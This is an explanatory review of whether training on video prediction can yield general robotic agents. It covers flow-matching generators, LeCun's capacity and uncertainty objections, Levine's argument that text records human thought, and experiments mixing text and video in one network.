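# Pixel and video prediction as a route to general agents: what such training can and cannot learn

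## The claim that predicting video can produce general agents

Video prediction means training a neural network to reproduce withheld video content, which may be the next frame, a masked patch, or a whole clip that fits a caption. Its best-known products are video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo. Some researchers think that a network that predicts enough video will learn about objects, space, motion and human skill, and that a robot or another agent can reuse this knowledge, much as chatbots and coding agents reuse what language models learn from predicting text.

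### Pre-training, representations and policies

Training on video prediction follows the example of language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. The network assigns a probability to every candidate word, and engineers adjust its weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. This is called self-supervised learning because the correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label the data. Pre-training means doing this on a large and varied body of data before adapting the network to particular tasks. Engineers can train a network on video in the same way, by showing it the start of a clip, such as a ball rolling towards the edge of a table, and using the remaining frames as the correct answer.

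Other tasks can make use of the network through its internal activations, which researchers call its representation. If a simple formula can calculate the ball's speed from the activations while the network processes the ball clip, then the representation contains the speed. A second system that catches balls doesn't have to work it out from the image again.

A policy is the part of an agent that maps observations and goals to actions. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a technical blog post on robot learning, describes the usual robotic policy, which takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the red mug" and outputs a short run of joint commands and gripper settings. A factory arm that repeats one weld also has a policy, but it is not a general agent. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a family of models for robots and vehicles, gives a better example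 of a general agent, a home robot told to clear the dining table after dinner. It has to find the dishes, plan the job, move, and predict what its movements will do. *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026) quotes a more ambitious, "decades-out" goal from Vincent Sitzmann of MIT, which is to load a pre-trained AI onto a robot it has never seen and let it learn, by exploring, how the world and its own body work.

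A world model provides the kind of foresight needed in the dinner-table example. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as an internal model that captures how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on the agent's actions. A video generator that takes only a caption has no input for actions, so it can meet at most the first part of this definition.

### Training a video generator

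Current generators first compress the video with a network, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns a clip into a smaller array of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into frames. According to *FrameForge* (2026), the encoder in HunyuanVideo 1.5, a widely used open generator, divides height and width by 16 and the number of frames by roughly 4, and keeps 32 numbers at each remaining position. A clip of 121 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels, about five seconds long, contains about 335 million colour values. Its latent code has 31 × 45 × 80 positions with 32 numbers each, or about 3.6 million numbers, which is about 94 times fewer.

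The generator proper learns from these codes. Take the clean code $z_0$ of a training clip, draw an array $z_1$ of random noise of the same size, and mix the two in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, so that $z_\tau = (1-\tau)z_0 + \tau z_1$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$ and some conditioning information $c$, such as a caption. Its task is to output the difference between the noise and the clean code. *WorldCast* (2026) writes out the loss, which goes by the name of flow matching:

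$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,v_\theta(z_\tau,\tau,c) - (z_1 - z_0)\,\big\|^2$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over training clips, noise draws and values of $\tau$. A network that predicted the difference exactly could remove the noise in one step. When $\tau$ is high, though, the noise hides almost all of the clip, so many clips would fit the input and the network minimizes its loss by predicting the average of their differences. Generation therefore takes many small steps. The sampler starts from pure noise at $\tau = 1$, moves a little way along the network's estimate, computes a new estimate from there, and continues to $\tau = 0$, where the decoder turns the finished code into frames. The network is normally a transformer, the architecture behind language models. In the Wan generators that *Count Once, Carry Through* (2026) describes, it processes patches from all the code's frames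 together, so a patch late in the clip can depend on one near the start.

Conditioning steers what a video model generates. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors that the video patches attend to. To continue a given scene, *SCOPE* (2026), a model of first-person shooter games, puts a noise-free encoding of the first frame into the first time slot and computes the loss only on later frames. *WorldCrafter* (2026) describes models that produce longer videos by generating fixed-length chunks one after another.

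*Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) points out that what a video model can be used for depends heavily on the choice of $c$. Given only text, the model produces entertainment. Given a photograph of a table and an instruction, it produces a video of the task being done on that table, which is something like a plan. Given a frame and a robot command, it acts as a simulator, since it has to show what the command would do. When that paper was written, the field had not settled on one way of generating video. By July 2026, *Moving Alphabet* (2026) could treat a latent code with flow matching as the standard recipe and expect its findings to carry over to deployed systems.

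### Pixels, codes and features

A network can predict raw pixels (the colour values of the frames), a latent code that a decoder turns back into a picture, or learned features that summarise the missing content. These features need not contain enough detail to recover the image, so for a tree in the wind they may leave out where each leaf is.

Most systems that people call pixel models predict latent codes. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026), a survey, lists a compression module as the first component of a typical generator. In Cosmos 3, the compression network stays frozen throughout the generator's training, which therefore cannot change what information the code keeps. Compression weakens one version of the objection to pixel prediction, because the encoder removes much of the redundancy between neighbouring pixels before the generator's loss is computed. But a code that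 must reconstruct the picture still has to keep the pattern of the wallpaper, whether or not a robot will ever need it. Predicting raw pixels carries the same requirement, so it is reasonable to call both methods pixel prediction.

### Two statements from 2024

OpenAI introduced Sora in February 2024 with a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators*, which described larger video models as "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". As evidence, it offered clips in which people and objects moved consistently through space as the camera turned and often persisted while hidden, and a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. When prompts mentioned Minecraft, Sora controlled the player with a basic policy and rendered the game world around it. OpenAI had built in no notion of objects or three dimensions, and it attributed these abilities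 to scale alone.

The report also listed failures: glass did not shatter properly, food did not always change when somebody ate it, and objects appeared from nowhere. It described its evaluation as qualitative. Clips evaluated this way can show that a model is able to preserve a hidden object, but not how often it does so. A simulator is also not yet an agent. OpenAI's launch page, *Sora*, connected the two by stating the goal of training models that "help people solve problems that require real-world ...".

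Yang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, made the fuller case that year. They argue that video generation will be to the physical world what language modelling is to the digital world, and they base this on three reasons language models became useful. Text captures broad information from the internet. Almost any language task, from translation to question answering, can be done by producing text. And language models can interact with people, tools and feedback.

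Yang and colleagues argue that video can provide a common format for different tasks and different robots. A user can have a video model estimate depth by showing it a few photographs, each followed by its depth map, then a new photograph, and having it generate the next frame. Two robots with different joints and sensors can hardly learn from each other's records, but both can use a video of a hand closing on a cup. One model can therefore plan in pixels, and a smaller module can translate the plan into the controls of a particular robot. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on recorded Minecraft play to predict observations and actions in turn. The same network works as a world model when it predicts an observation and as a policy when it predicts an action.

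They acknowledge several obstacles. People film what interests them, so the internet has little footage of a Franka Panda robot arm folding clothes. Generated videos can show physically impossible events, such as cups jumping into robot hands. Most of the robot work they cite trained a separate video model for each robot, which loses much of the benefit of a shared format. They also grant that a world model for planning may not need to be a video model, and that earlier work often preferred models that predict a compact latent state.

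### The argument and its premises

Set out in order, the claim rests on four premises:

1. Video holds abundant information about the world, much of it absent from text.
2. To lower its prediction loss, a model has to represent the hidden state behind the frames and the laws that govern it.
3. Engineers can reuse that knowledge for new tasks with little further training.
4. They can link it cheaply to an agent's own actions.

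If all four hold, larger video models should lead towards general agents.

To support the first premise, Yang and colleagues give the example of teaching someone to tie a knot using only words. They also note that the description "a car driving down the street" leaves out the torque and friction at the wheels, which they think video captures implicitly. *NEWTON* (2026), which describes a system for physically plausible video generation, adds that one caption can fit many physically different motions, and that the generator cannot choose between them without more information. Yang and colleagues also argue that video is abundant, estimating that YouTube alone would take more than ten thousand years to watch. Critics reply that cameras do not record the decisive physical quantities. At a forum of Chinese world-model companies covered in 虎嗅网's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026), two speakers were 90% confident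 that video without physical signals such as force and touch is a seriously flawed basis for understanding the physical world.

The argument depends most on the second premise, which requires distinguishing the world from its picture. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write the state of the world at time $t$ as $w_t$. The next state depends on $w_t$ and on any action $a_t$, while the frame $x_t$ is only what a camera in a certain position records of $w_t$. For example, whether a nudge will send a glass over the edge of a table depends partly on the glass's mass and the friction of the surface, but neither is visible in the frame. The hope is that a model that predicts frames well must have inferred something equivalent to $w_t$.

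In *World of World Modeling*, a Stanford lecture, Google DeepMind researcher Gu (2026) puts this as an equation, "Prediction = Understanding". Gu takes the argument from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of forecasting that considers every computer program able to reproduce the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. The shortest program for a long film of bouncing balls would presumably contain the laws of bouncing, because a list of every pixel would be far longer. However, the ideal forecaster has unlimited computing time, while a trained network has a fixed size, and training lowers its loss by whatever means come first. The best-known objection, from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is that a pixel loss makes a model use its capacity on unpredictable detail that no action depends on, and that the model can end up producing convincing pictures without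 representing the state that determines what happens next.

The third premise is reuse, which made pre-training worthwhile for language. Cosmos 3 is designed for similar reuse in robotics, with developers continuing to train the model on data from their own robot without changing its architecture. Sitzmann sees the appeal, since video also records human skills and how tasks break down into parts. But in *The Bitter Lesson of Computer Vision*, an essay from early 2026, Sitzmann called the idea speculative, having found no clear demonstration that video models turn easily into policies. Stronger evidence came in June, when NVIDIA published Cosmos 3 and a version of it ranked first on RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots. However, the ranking doesn't show that a little further training is enough, because NVIDIA had adapted the model on DROID, a dataset of more than 50,000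 robot demonstrations.

An agent also needs a way to turn predicted video into actions. Yang and colleagues propose generating a video of the task and passing it to an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that leads from one observation to the next. NVIDIA's blog post suggests this might be relatively easy, since inferring an action from a known outcome is usually simpler than inferring it from an instruction alone. The post lists this as a hypothesis because clean matched comparisons are lacking. Sitzmann objects, as Woods reports, that "pixels don't control a robot", and his essay adds that a video model that responds to actions must learn from paired records of actions and observations, which robotics lacks.

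The premises can fail separately. NVIDIA's post describes a single informal trial in which Veo 3.1 was given one photograph and had to generate a video of a robot arm pressing a toaster lever and then picking up an orange. The motion was smooth and the actions were in the right order, but the lever did not go all the way down, and the two-fingered gripper turned into a hand with four fingers. A video like that may still show a usable next action despite getting the mechanics and the robot's body wrong, so a policy could benefit from video pre-training even where the second premise is only partly true.

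### Who holds the view in 2026

Gu makes this claim almost without qualification. The Stanford slides call video models "the missing foundation model", which would reason in space and time as language models reason with symbols, and state that physical AGI is achievable through them. Jim Fan of NVIDIA draws what he calls the Great Parallel between the history of language models and the future of robotics. Humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* reports that he is now betting on the world action model, a robot policy that predicts future observations together with actions. OpenAI, short of computing power, closed the Sora app in 2026, but a spokesperson said the research team would continue working on world simulation to advance robotics, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

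Investment in world models is a poor guide to how many others accept the claim. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, reports that LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li each raised about $1 billion for world-model companies. LeCun's company is betting against pixel prediction, and Li's focuses on 3D space. The start-up Odyssey is closer to the claim because it plans to learn physics, human behaviour and cause and effect directly from video.

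Others accept part of the argument. NVIDIA's post predicts that the winning robot models will be hybrids that also draw on vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text. Sitzmann regards video generation as a clearly scalable pre-training objective but doubts that it will solve embodied intelligence, or even that the final solution will need it. An agent also has to explore, remember over long periods, keep learning and react in real time, all of which he considers open problems. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports a more basic doubt from Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who says nobody yet knows whether an internal model of physical reality, however good, would bring general intelligence.

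## What a pixel prediction loss rewards

The argument's second premise is that a model has to represent the hidden state of a scene to lower its prediction loss. An ideal predictor does have to represent any hidden fact that past frames reveal and future frames depend on. A real network falls short of this ideal, and what it learns depends on how much representing each fact lowers the loss.

### The ideal predictor

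Let $x$ be the past frames of a clip and $y$ the frames that follow. A model assigns a probability $q(y\mid x)$ to every possible future. A common loss is $-\log_2 q(y\mid x)$, the number of bits it would take to encode the true future using the model's probabilities. The average of this loss over all clips splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(y\mid x)\big] = H(y\mid x) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

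The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities $p$, and no model can reduce it. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they agree. The best possible predictor therefore gives every future its true probability, which requires using everything in the past that helps predict the future.

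Suppose a set of clips all show a screen standing on a table. In half of them, a ball has just rolled behind the screen and will come out two seconds later. In the other half, there is no ball. The current frame looks the same either way, so a model that uses only that frame can do no better than give each outcome a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit per clip. A model that also uses the earlier frames avoids this loss, so training rewards keeping track of the hidden ball. It also rewards inferring the ball's speed, which determines when the ball reappears.

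Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) relied on similar reasoning in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, where they trained an early network to predict video frames. They postulated that the better such a system predicted, the better its internal features should be. LeCun has since turned against pixel prediction.

The argument holds at the minimum of the loss, which a finite network doesn't reach. If tracking the ball lowers the loss by one bit and the network's loss is a tenth of a bit above the minimum, the network must be tracking the ball in most clips. If its loss is fifty bits above the minimum, it may not be tracking the ball at all. Nobody knows the minimum for real video, so engineers can't infer from a falling loss which facts the network has learned.

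Rare events also have little effect on the average loss. If knowing a fact lowers the loss by one bit in one clip out of ten thousand, it lowers the average by a ten-thousandth of a bit, and knowing the weight of a vase that nobody touches doesn't lower it at all. The argument also doesn't show how a network represents a fact. The network's output has to depend on the ball's speed, but memorising similar clips could be enough to produce that dependence within the training data, and theorems about learned features need assumptions beyond a low loss.

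### Uncertainty and the blurred ball

Critics of pixel prediction often treat two objections as one. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes LeCun's remark that predicting every detail means training a system "to do something that's impossible", and explains that such training forces the system to model noise as though noise were the essence of intelligence. The first objection is about uncertainty, while the second is about how a model uses its capacity and needs a different answer.

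To see the problem of uncertainty, let a ball start at position 0 and roll to −1 or +1 with equal chance. A network that has to output a single position $a$ under a squared-error loss has an expected loss of

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(a+1)^2 = a^2+1$$

Suppose a ball is equally likely to end up at $+1$ or $-1$, and a network trained with squared error predicts its position as $a$. The expected loss is $a^2+1$, which is lowest at $a=0$, where the ball never ends up. A guess of $+1$ is right half the time, but its expected loss is twice as high. A network that predicts pixels averages the possible outcomes at each pixel, so it produces two half-transparent balls, or a smear if there are many possible end positions.

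Mathieu and colleagues gave this explanation for the blurry predictions of their time. Absolute error helps only a little, since every guess between −1 and +1 does equally well in the ball example. They tested their networks on 378 clips of human actions and scored the moving parts of the image by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means a closer match. A network trained on squared error scored 27.6 when predicting the next frame from four earlier ones, below the 28.6 from copying the last frame. On the second frame, which the network predicted partly from its own output, it scored 22.5 and copying scored 26.3.

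Their main remedy was a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish real continuations from generated ones. An averaged ball resembles no real continuation, so the discriminator easily rejects it, and the predictor does better by predicting one outcome. Adding the discriminator and a loss term that compares edges in the predicted and real images raised the scores to 31.5 and 28.0. But the predictor still gave only one answer for each input, and they observed no difference when they added random noise to the input.

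A latent-variable model can produce different outcomes because it has an extra input. In the ball example, this input works like a coin flip. The network outputs −1 on heads and +1 on tails, so each draw gives one definite future. In real video, the variable has to cover everything the earlier frames don't reveal, including the texture of a carpet the camera hasn't reached. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun described years of such attempts with adversarial networks, variational autoencoders and other methods as essentially "a complete failure".

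Diffusion and flow matching have been far more successful. The random noise from which they start takes the place of the coin. The flow-matching loss is still a squared error. With clean positions $z_0=\pm1$ and noise $z_1$ from a standard normal distribution, the best estimate of the clean position from the mixture $z_\tau$ is

$$\hat z_0=\tanh\!\left(\frac{(1-\tau)\,z_\tau}{\tau^2}\right)$$

At $\tau=1$ the estimate is 0, which is again the blurred ball. The table shows a sampler that starts from a noise value of 0.5 and takes four steps. At each step it moves toward the current estimate, first a quarter of the way, then a third, then half, then all the way.

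| Noise level $\tau$ | Current value | Estimate of clean position | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A start at −0.5 mirrors this and ends at −1. Positive and negative starts are equally likely, so the sampler produces each outcome half the time. Every estimate is an average of the two outcomes, but each step makes one outcome more likely, and the next average gives that outcome more weight.

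In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers credit the first Sora with popularising diffusion for video. The blur objection, which Mathieu and colleagues presented in 2016, therefore no longer applies to current generators. Diffusion can also generate video frame by frame. Woods describes a project that combined it with language models' next-token method so that a model can keep generating frames without becoming unstable. A start-up built on this work to make Oasis, a game in which users play Minecraft inside a video model.

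LeCun's objection in the podcast, that nobody can represent distributions over video "in ways that are useful", still partly holds, because samples are awkward to use for some purposes. Suppose a planned movement has a one-in-twenty chance of tipping over a glass. Even if the generator produces accidents at exactly that rate, a robot that checks the plan with 20 generated clips will see no accident 36% of the time, and each clip takes many steps to compute.

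雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a report on LeCun's keynote at a computer vision conference in September 2026, presents a more sweeping version. The next frames from a camera in the corner of a room depend on whether somebody walks in and whether the light changes, which the current frame doesn't show. Exact prediction is therefore impossible, but a generator only has to assign such events reasonable probabilities.

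### How the loss divides a model's capacity

A generator that handles uncertainty well may still spend most of its capacity on details no robot needs. Suppose a clip shows a hand pushing a cup across a patterned tablecloth. The cup can end up in eight equally likely places, so its motion carries $\log_2 8=3$ bits, while the weave of the cloth, the grain of the table and the lighting carry 10,000 bits. Predicting from the push exactly where the cup will go lowers the loss by 3 bits, but encoding the texture 0.1% more efficiently lowers it by 10 bits. If the network has room for only one of these improvements, training favours the texture, even though a robot that has to catch the cup needs to know where it will go.

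Squared error has a similar bias because it adds up errors over the area of the picture. A ball 20 pixels across covers about 0.03% of a 1280 by 720 pixel frame.

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that pixel prediction forces a model to devote capacity to texture, lighting and other variation that may be irrelevant to reasoning or action. LeCun's example in the podcast is a self-driving car on a windy day. The car can't predict the half-chaotic motion of the leaves along the road and has no reason to, yet a system that predicts pixels devotes "a huge amount of resources" to such details.

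However, the example of the leaves combines random detail with detail that a network can learn. The truly random part of their motion belongs to the entropy $H$, which adds the same amount to every model's loss, so a network can't lower its loss by devoting capacity to it. Randomness does make the training signal noisier, and a 3-bit effect is then harder to pick out. But the detail that takes up capacity is the learnable kind, such as how the leaves of a certain tree typically flutter or how the tablecloth's pattern continues once the cup has moved. LeCun's remedy is to discard what a model can't predict, but an encoder that followed this rule alone could keep the tablecloth's pattern, because the pattern is predictable.

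Engineers can change how much texture counts by compressing the video or by changing how often the model trains at each noise level. When $\tau$ is high, the noise hides fine texture and leaves only the layout and large movements to estimate, so training more often at high $\tau$ gives more weight to where the cup is. But neither method is based on which objects matter, and the noise can hide a small, important object along with the weave of the cloth.

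### LeCun's case from 2024 to 2026

LeCun has made both objections since OpenAI introduced Sora. In February 2024 he called modelling the world for action by generating pixels "wasteful and doomed to failure" (The Decoder, *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*). He argued mainly that uncertainty is easy to handle in text, which has a finite set of symbols, but too difficult to handle in continuous sensory input. He saw nothing wrong with generating pixels to make videos (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Video-Generating AI Is “Doomed to Failure,” Says Meta’s Top AI Scientist*), so better-looking videos are not evidence against his view.

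The following month, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, set out the case in four premises under the heading that generative architectures "do not work for images":

1. The world is only partially predictable.
2. A predictive model should represent multiple predictions.
3. Probabilistic models are intractable in high-dimensional continuous domains.
4. Generative models must predict every detail of the world.

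Few researchers would dispute that the world is only partly predictable or that a model should allow for several outcomes. Diffusion models allow for them by sampling. Probabilistic models are intractable only in the narrow sense that nobody can add up probabilities over all possible videos, and a sampler doesn't need that sum. The Harvard slides included Emu, Meta's image generator, as an example of what self-supervised learning can do, so the heading can't have meant that generators fail to make good images.

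The remaining premise, about detail, is the capacity argument. It is broadly right about the training objective, because a generator's code has to decode to a full picture. The harm depends on how much capacity the detail takes up.

*SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, September 2025) repeats the four premises and extends the heading to video. But the same slides present Navigation World Models, a project LeCun co-authored, in which a model generates video of what a camera would see after a series of movements and is used for planning. At least for navigation, this is hard to reconcile with the view that generating pixels for action is doomed.

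LeCun has always accepted that sensory data contain a lot of information, but he has lowered his estimate of their volume. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old child had seen 50 times as much data as a language model. By 2025 he had cut the assumed data rate of the optic nerve by a factor of ten and raised his figure for a language model's training text from 20 trillion to 90 trillion bytes, which left the child only slightly ahead.

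A larger change appears in LeCun's slides for a lecture at Brown University, *World Models: Enabling the next AI revolution* (April 2026). On one slide, he still describes pixel-level prediction as blurry and cites the 2016 paper. On the next, he acknowledges that a latent variable can cover the range of possible outcomes and that diffusion models can sample it. He adds that this needs regularisation, meaning a limit on how much information the variable may carry. He has dropped the line about intractability but still advises colleagues to abandon probabilistic models.

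In the Brown slides, LeCun bases more of his argument on abstraction. A model that preserves details becomes inaccurate or requires too much computation when predicting over long periods, whereas a coarser description can stay accurate. He often illustrates this with a trip from New York to Paris, which nobody could plan as a sequence of muscle movements. Brown University (2026) reports that he also complained in the lecture that almost no current AI agent can predict the outcome of its own actions. He agrees with advocates of video models that machines should learn by prediction, but he thinks they should predict learned features instead of pixels.

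LeCun holds this conclusion as firmly as before. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes him as saying in January that a generative model that predicts every detail of the future "will fail". According to 网易's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026), he told a robotics workshop in November that a world model should learn abstract regularities that are predictable and help a machine to act, rather than generate realistic video or simulate every physical detail.

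In 2024 LeCun argued mainly that nobody could model the uncertainty of video properly, but progress in diffusion models has since weakened that claim. By 2026 he relied more on the argument that pixels are the wrong level of description. That argument is harder to refute, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because wasted capacity and errors over long periods are matters of degree.

### Scale and unknown future tasks

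Defenders of pixel prediction can reply that what a network learns next depends on the gain from each additional unit of capacity, not on the total number of bits. Suppose the first unit spent on texture saves 10 bits, the second 5, the third 3.3 and the $n$-th $10/n$, while a single unit is enough to learn the cup's motion. Training then favours spending three units on texture before one on the cup, because a fourth unit of texture would save only 2.5 bits, less than learning the cup's motion would. A large enough network therefore does learn the motion, though late. Laws of motion also have the advantage of applying to every clip, while a particular tablecloth appears in few. OpenAI's observation that Sora's consistency came from scale fits this account.

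The difficulty is how late the network learns the useful facts. If the cup's motion depends on friction and contact forces that take 100 units of capacity to learn, the gain is only 0.03 bits per unit. Texture is then the better use of capacity for the first 333 units, so the network needs about 433 units to learn the motion, compared with 4 in the easier case. Scaling up still works, but it takes roughly a hundred times as much capacity. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the corresponding ones for real video.

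*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) compared feature prediction and reconstruction directly in a simpler system with one adjustable parameter, the level of noise. It used ablations, which remove parts of a method one at a time, to isolate the role of reconstruction. It did not conclude categorically in favour of feature prediction or against reconstruction. Results from such a controlled system are weak evidence about internet video, but they do count against the idea that a reconstruction loss is always to blame.

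Another reply is that nobody knows in advance which details a future task will need. A robot that pushes cups can ignore the weave of the tablecloth, but one that mends cloth needs it. Fluttering leaves can show a drone the wind direction. Predictability is also a poor guide to importance, since whether a child will run into the road is hard to predict but vital for a driver to consider. A model that discards detail may therefore lack information that a later task requires. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) concerns a "velocity blind spot" in world models that predict features, and a robot can hardly catch a ball without information about the ball's speed.

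But a model that keeps every detail may still get the important ones wrong. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) cites a 2020 finding by Lambert and colleagues that a learned model's accuracy is only loosely related to how well an agent can act with it, and that a lower loss can accompany worse control. The paper examines the same mismatch in models that predict features. Predicting features instead of pixels changes which details count, but neither loss weights details by their importance to a task. Some researchers have instead trained models to be accurate about whatever affects the value of an outcome. This requires a reward to define value, so it gives up some of the generality that makes pre-training on unlabelled video attractive.

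## Why predicting text gave broad abilities before predicting video did

The argument for training on video starts from the premise that video holds abundant information about the world, much of it absent from text. Researchers thought of building intelligent systems by predicting video before they thought of doing so by predicting text, yet text prediction was the first to produce systems that could do many kinds of useful work. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, has offered an influential explanation. He argues that text gives a predictor the results of human thought, which video does not.

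### Text as a record of human thought

Levine's June 2025 essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, sets out the argument, starting with a tempting inference. Scientists trust simple theories that explain a lot, such as Hooke's law for springs. Next-word prediction is also simple and produces many of the abilities of a human mind, so perhaps the brain learns in a similar way. If so, a network that predicts video should learn about the physical world much as people do.

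Levine argues instead that language models skip this kind of learning. People have already observed the world, decided what matters, reasoned about it and written down the results. A network that predicts their writing can copy some of this thinking without discovering how people learned to do it. Levine calls this an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". A video predictor has no such record to copy and has to learn what is important on its own.

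In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine gave the example of a camera pointed out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A network could improve its predictions by learning how people behave in crowds or how ice particles move in a cloud, and either could take up all its capacity. A person describing the view would probably mention the pedestrians and leave out the ice.

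The capacity problem is less severe for text because a writer has already selected which details to include. In the earlier example of a cup pushed across a tablecloth, the cup's final position accounted for 3 bits out of about 10,000. A language model might encode the sentence "the cup slid to the far left corner" in 30 bits, and the same 3 bits would then be a tenth of the total. These figures are invented for illustration.

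If Levine is right, language models should pick up reasoning that people have written out more easily than skills they rarely put into words. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained 16 language models, each on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a single kind of source, then connected each to an image encoder and trained it to answer questions about pictures. On questions about space, counting and visual puzzles, the best models had learned from code, mathematics and academic text, or from writing rich in visual description, such as texts about art and food. Adding more reasoning text kept improving the results, while the benefit of visual description soon levelled off. Perception depended more on the image encoder and the training on pictures.

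*Grounding in the Dark* (2026) goes further in substituting text for video. It trains a language model to locate events in sequences of up to 100 written descriptions, then replaces the descriptions' vectors with vectors computed from video frames. The language model needs no training on video, but the method relies on an encoder that gives frames and descriptions comparable vectors.

Unlike Levine, Han and colleagues interpret their findings as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that good models of text and of images converge on the same description of the world because both kinds of data come from the same world. Researchers test this by checking whether pictures that are close together in a vision model have captions that are close together in a language model. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) found that separately trained video and text models match better when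 the comparison uses more frames and more captions. However, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) cites findings that some results depend strongly on the test procedure, and that newer language models no longer follow the trend of better models matching more closely. Even a close match would only mean that the two models group scenes in similar ways, which they could do without being able to predict what happens next in any scene.

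### Choices, contact and force in video

Levine's window example is close to a worst case for video. Much of the footage on the internet shows people doing things, filmed by other people who chose where to point the camera. In a cooking video, the cook decides when to turn the omelette, and an editor cuts out the minutes of waiting. Such video records human choices, as text does, so it differs less from text than Levine's example suggests.

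Video usually shows what somebody chose, but not their reasons or the alternatives they rejected. A film of a chess game shows a player moving a knight, while a book about the game may explain why moving the bishop would have lost. Narration can supply some of the reasons, but that information comes from language.

Video records how an action unfolds better than text does. The sentence "She squeezed the sponge until it dripped" leaves out how fast her fingers closed, where they touched the sponge, and how far it gave way before water appeared. Video shot at 30 frames per second, with a clear view of her fingers, shows when they touched the sponge to within about a thirtieth of a second. Few people would write down such details, and most could not describe them accurately if they tried.

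Video only partly reveals force. By Hooke's law, a spring compressed by a distance $x$ pushes back with a force $F = kx$, where $k$ is its stiffness. A camera can show $x$ but not $k$. If a mass $m$ then bounces on the spring, the frequency of the bounce reveals the ratio $k/m$, but not $k$ or $m$ separately. In any mechanical scene, acceleration is force divided by mass, so doubling every mass and every force would leave every frame unchanged.

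A network can therefore learn from video which of two pushes on the same box was harder, but to estimate a force in newtons it needs outside knowledge, such as the weight of a full one-litre bottle. Text or a force sensor could supply that fact. This supports a limited version of the first premise. Video holds physical information that text lacks, but some of what a gripper needs is missing from both the picture and the usual caption.

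The amount of video is a poor guide to how much of this information a network can use. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's video is equivalent to roughly 1,350 trillion text tokens, about 2.6 times the indexed web. Any such figure depends on how video is converted to tokens. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, a minute of video becomes 15,360 tokens. At 30 frames per second it becomes 460,800, although most of the additional frames nearly repeat their neighbours.

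### Training one network on text and video

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University, including LeCun, directly tested what video adds to a language model. They describe text as "a lossy compression of reality", so for them the selection that Levine counts as an advantage is a reason to train on images and video as well. They trained their networks from scratch because the existing abilities of a pretrained language model would confuse the comparison.

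Their standard network has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion of them for each token. It predicts the next token of a text and uses flow matching to predict images and video frames. The video runs at one frame per second. A frozen encoder called SigLIP 2 turns each frame into 256 tokens, and a separate decoder can turn them back into a picture.

SigLIP 2 learned from captioned images, so language had influenced the network's input even when the video had no captions. Its codes preserve a picture's meaning better than its detail. A simple classifier using the encoder's last layer identified a picture's category 86.3% of the time, compared with 12.8% for the first layer, but pictures decoded from the last layer were less accurate. The method therefore falls between ordinary pixel prediction and feature prediction.

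For the main comparison, Tong and colleagues trained one network on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. They measured language ability by perplexity. A perplexity of 13 means the network is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones. Adding uncaptioned video slightly improved perplexity on web text similar to the training data and slightly worsened it on a less familiar collection of notes. Captioned images worsened perplexity more, which the team attributes to the unusual style of captions.

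In a separate series of experiments, adding visual data to training did little damage to a network's language ability but brought no reliable benefit. At $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, a network trained on text and visual data had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text (lower is better), against 13.6 for a text-only network, an advantage of about 0.03 bits per token. With a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through a few of many small sub-networks, the text-only network did better, with a perplexity of 12.0 against 12.3, or about 0.04 bits per token.

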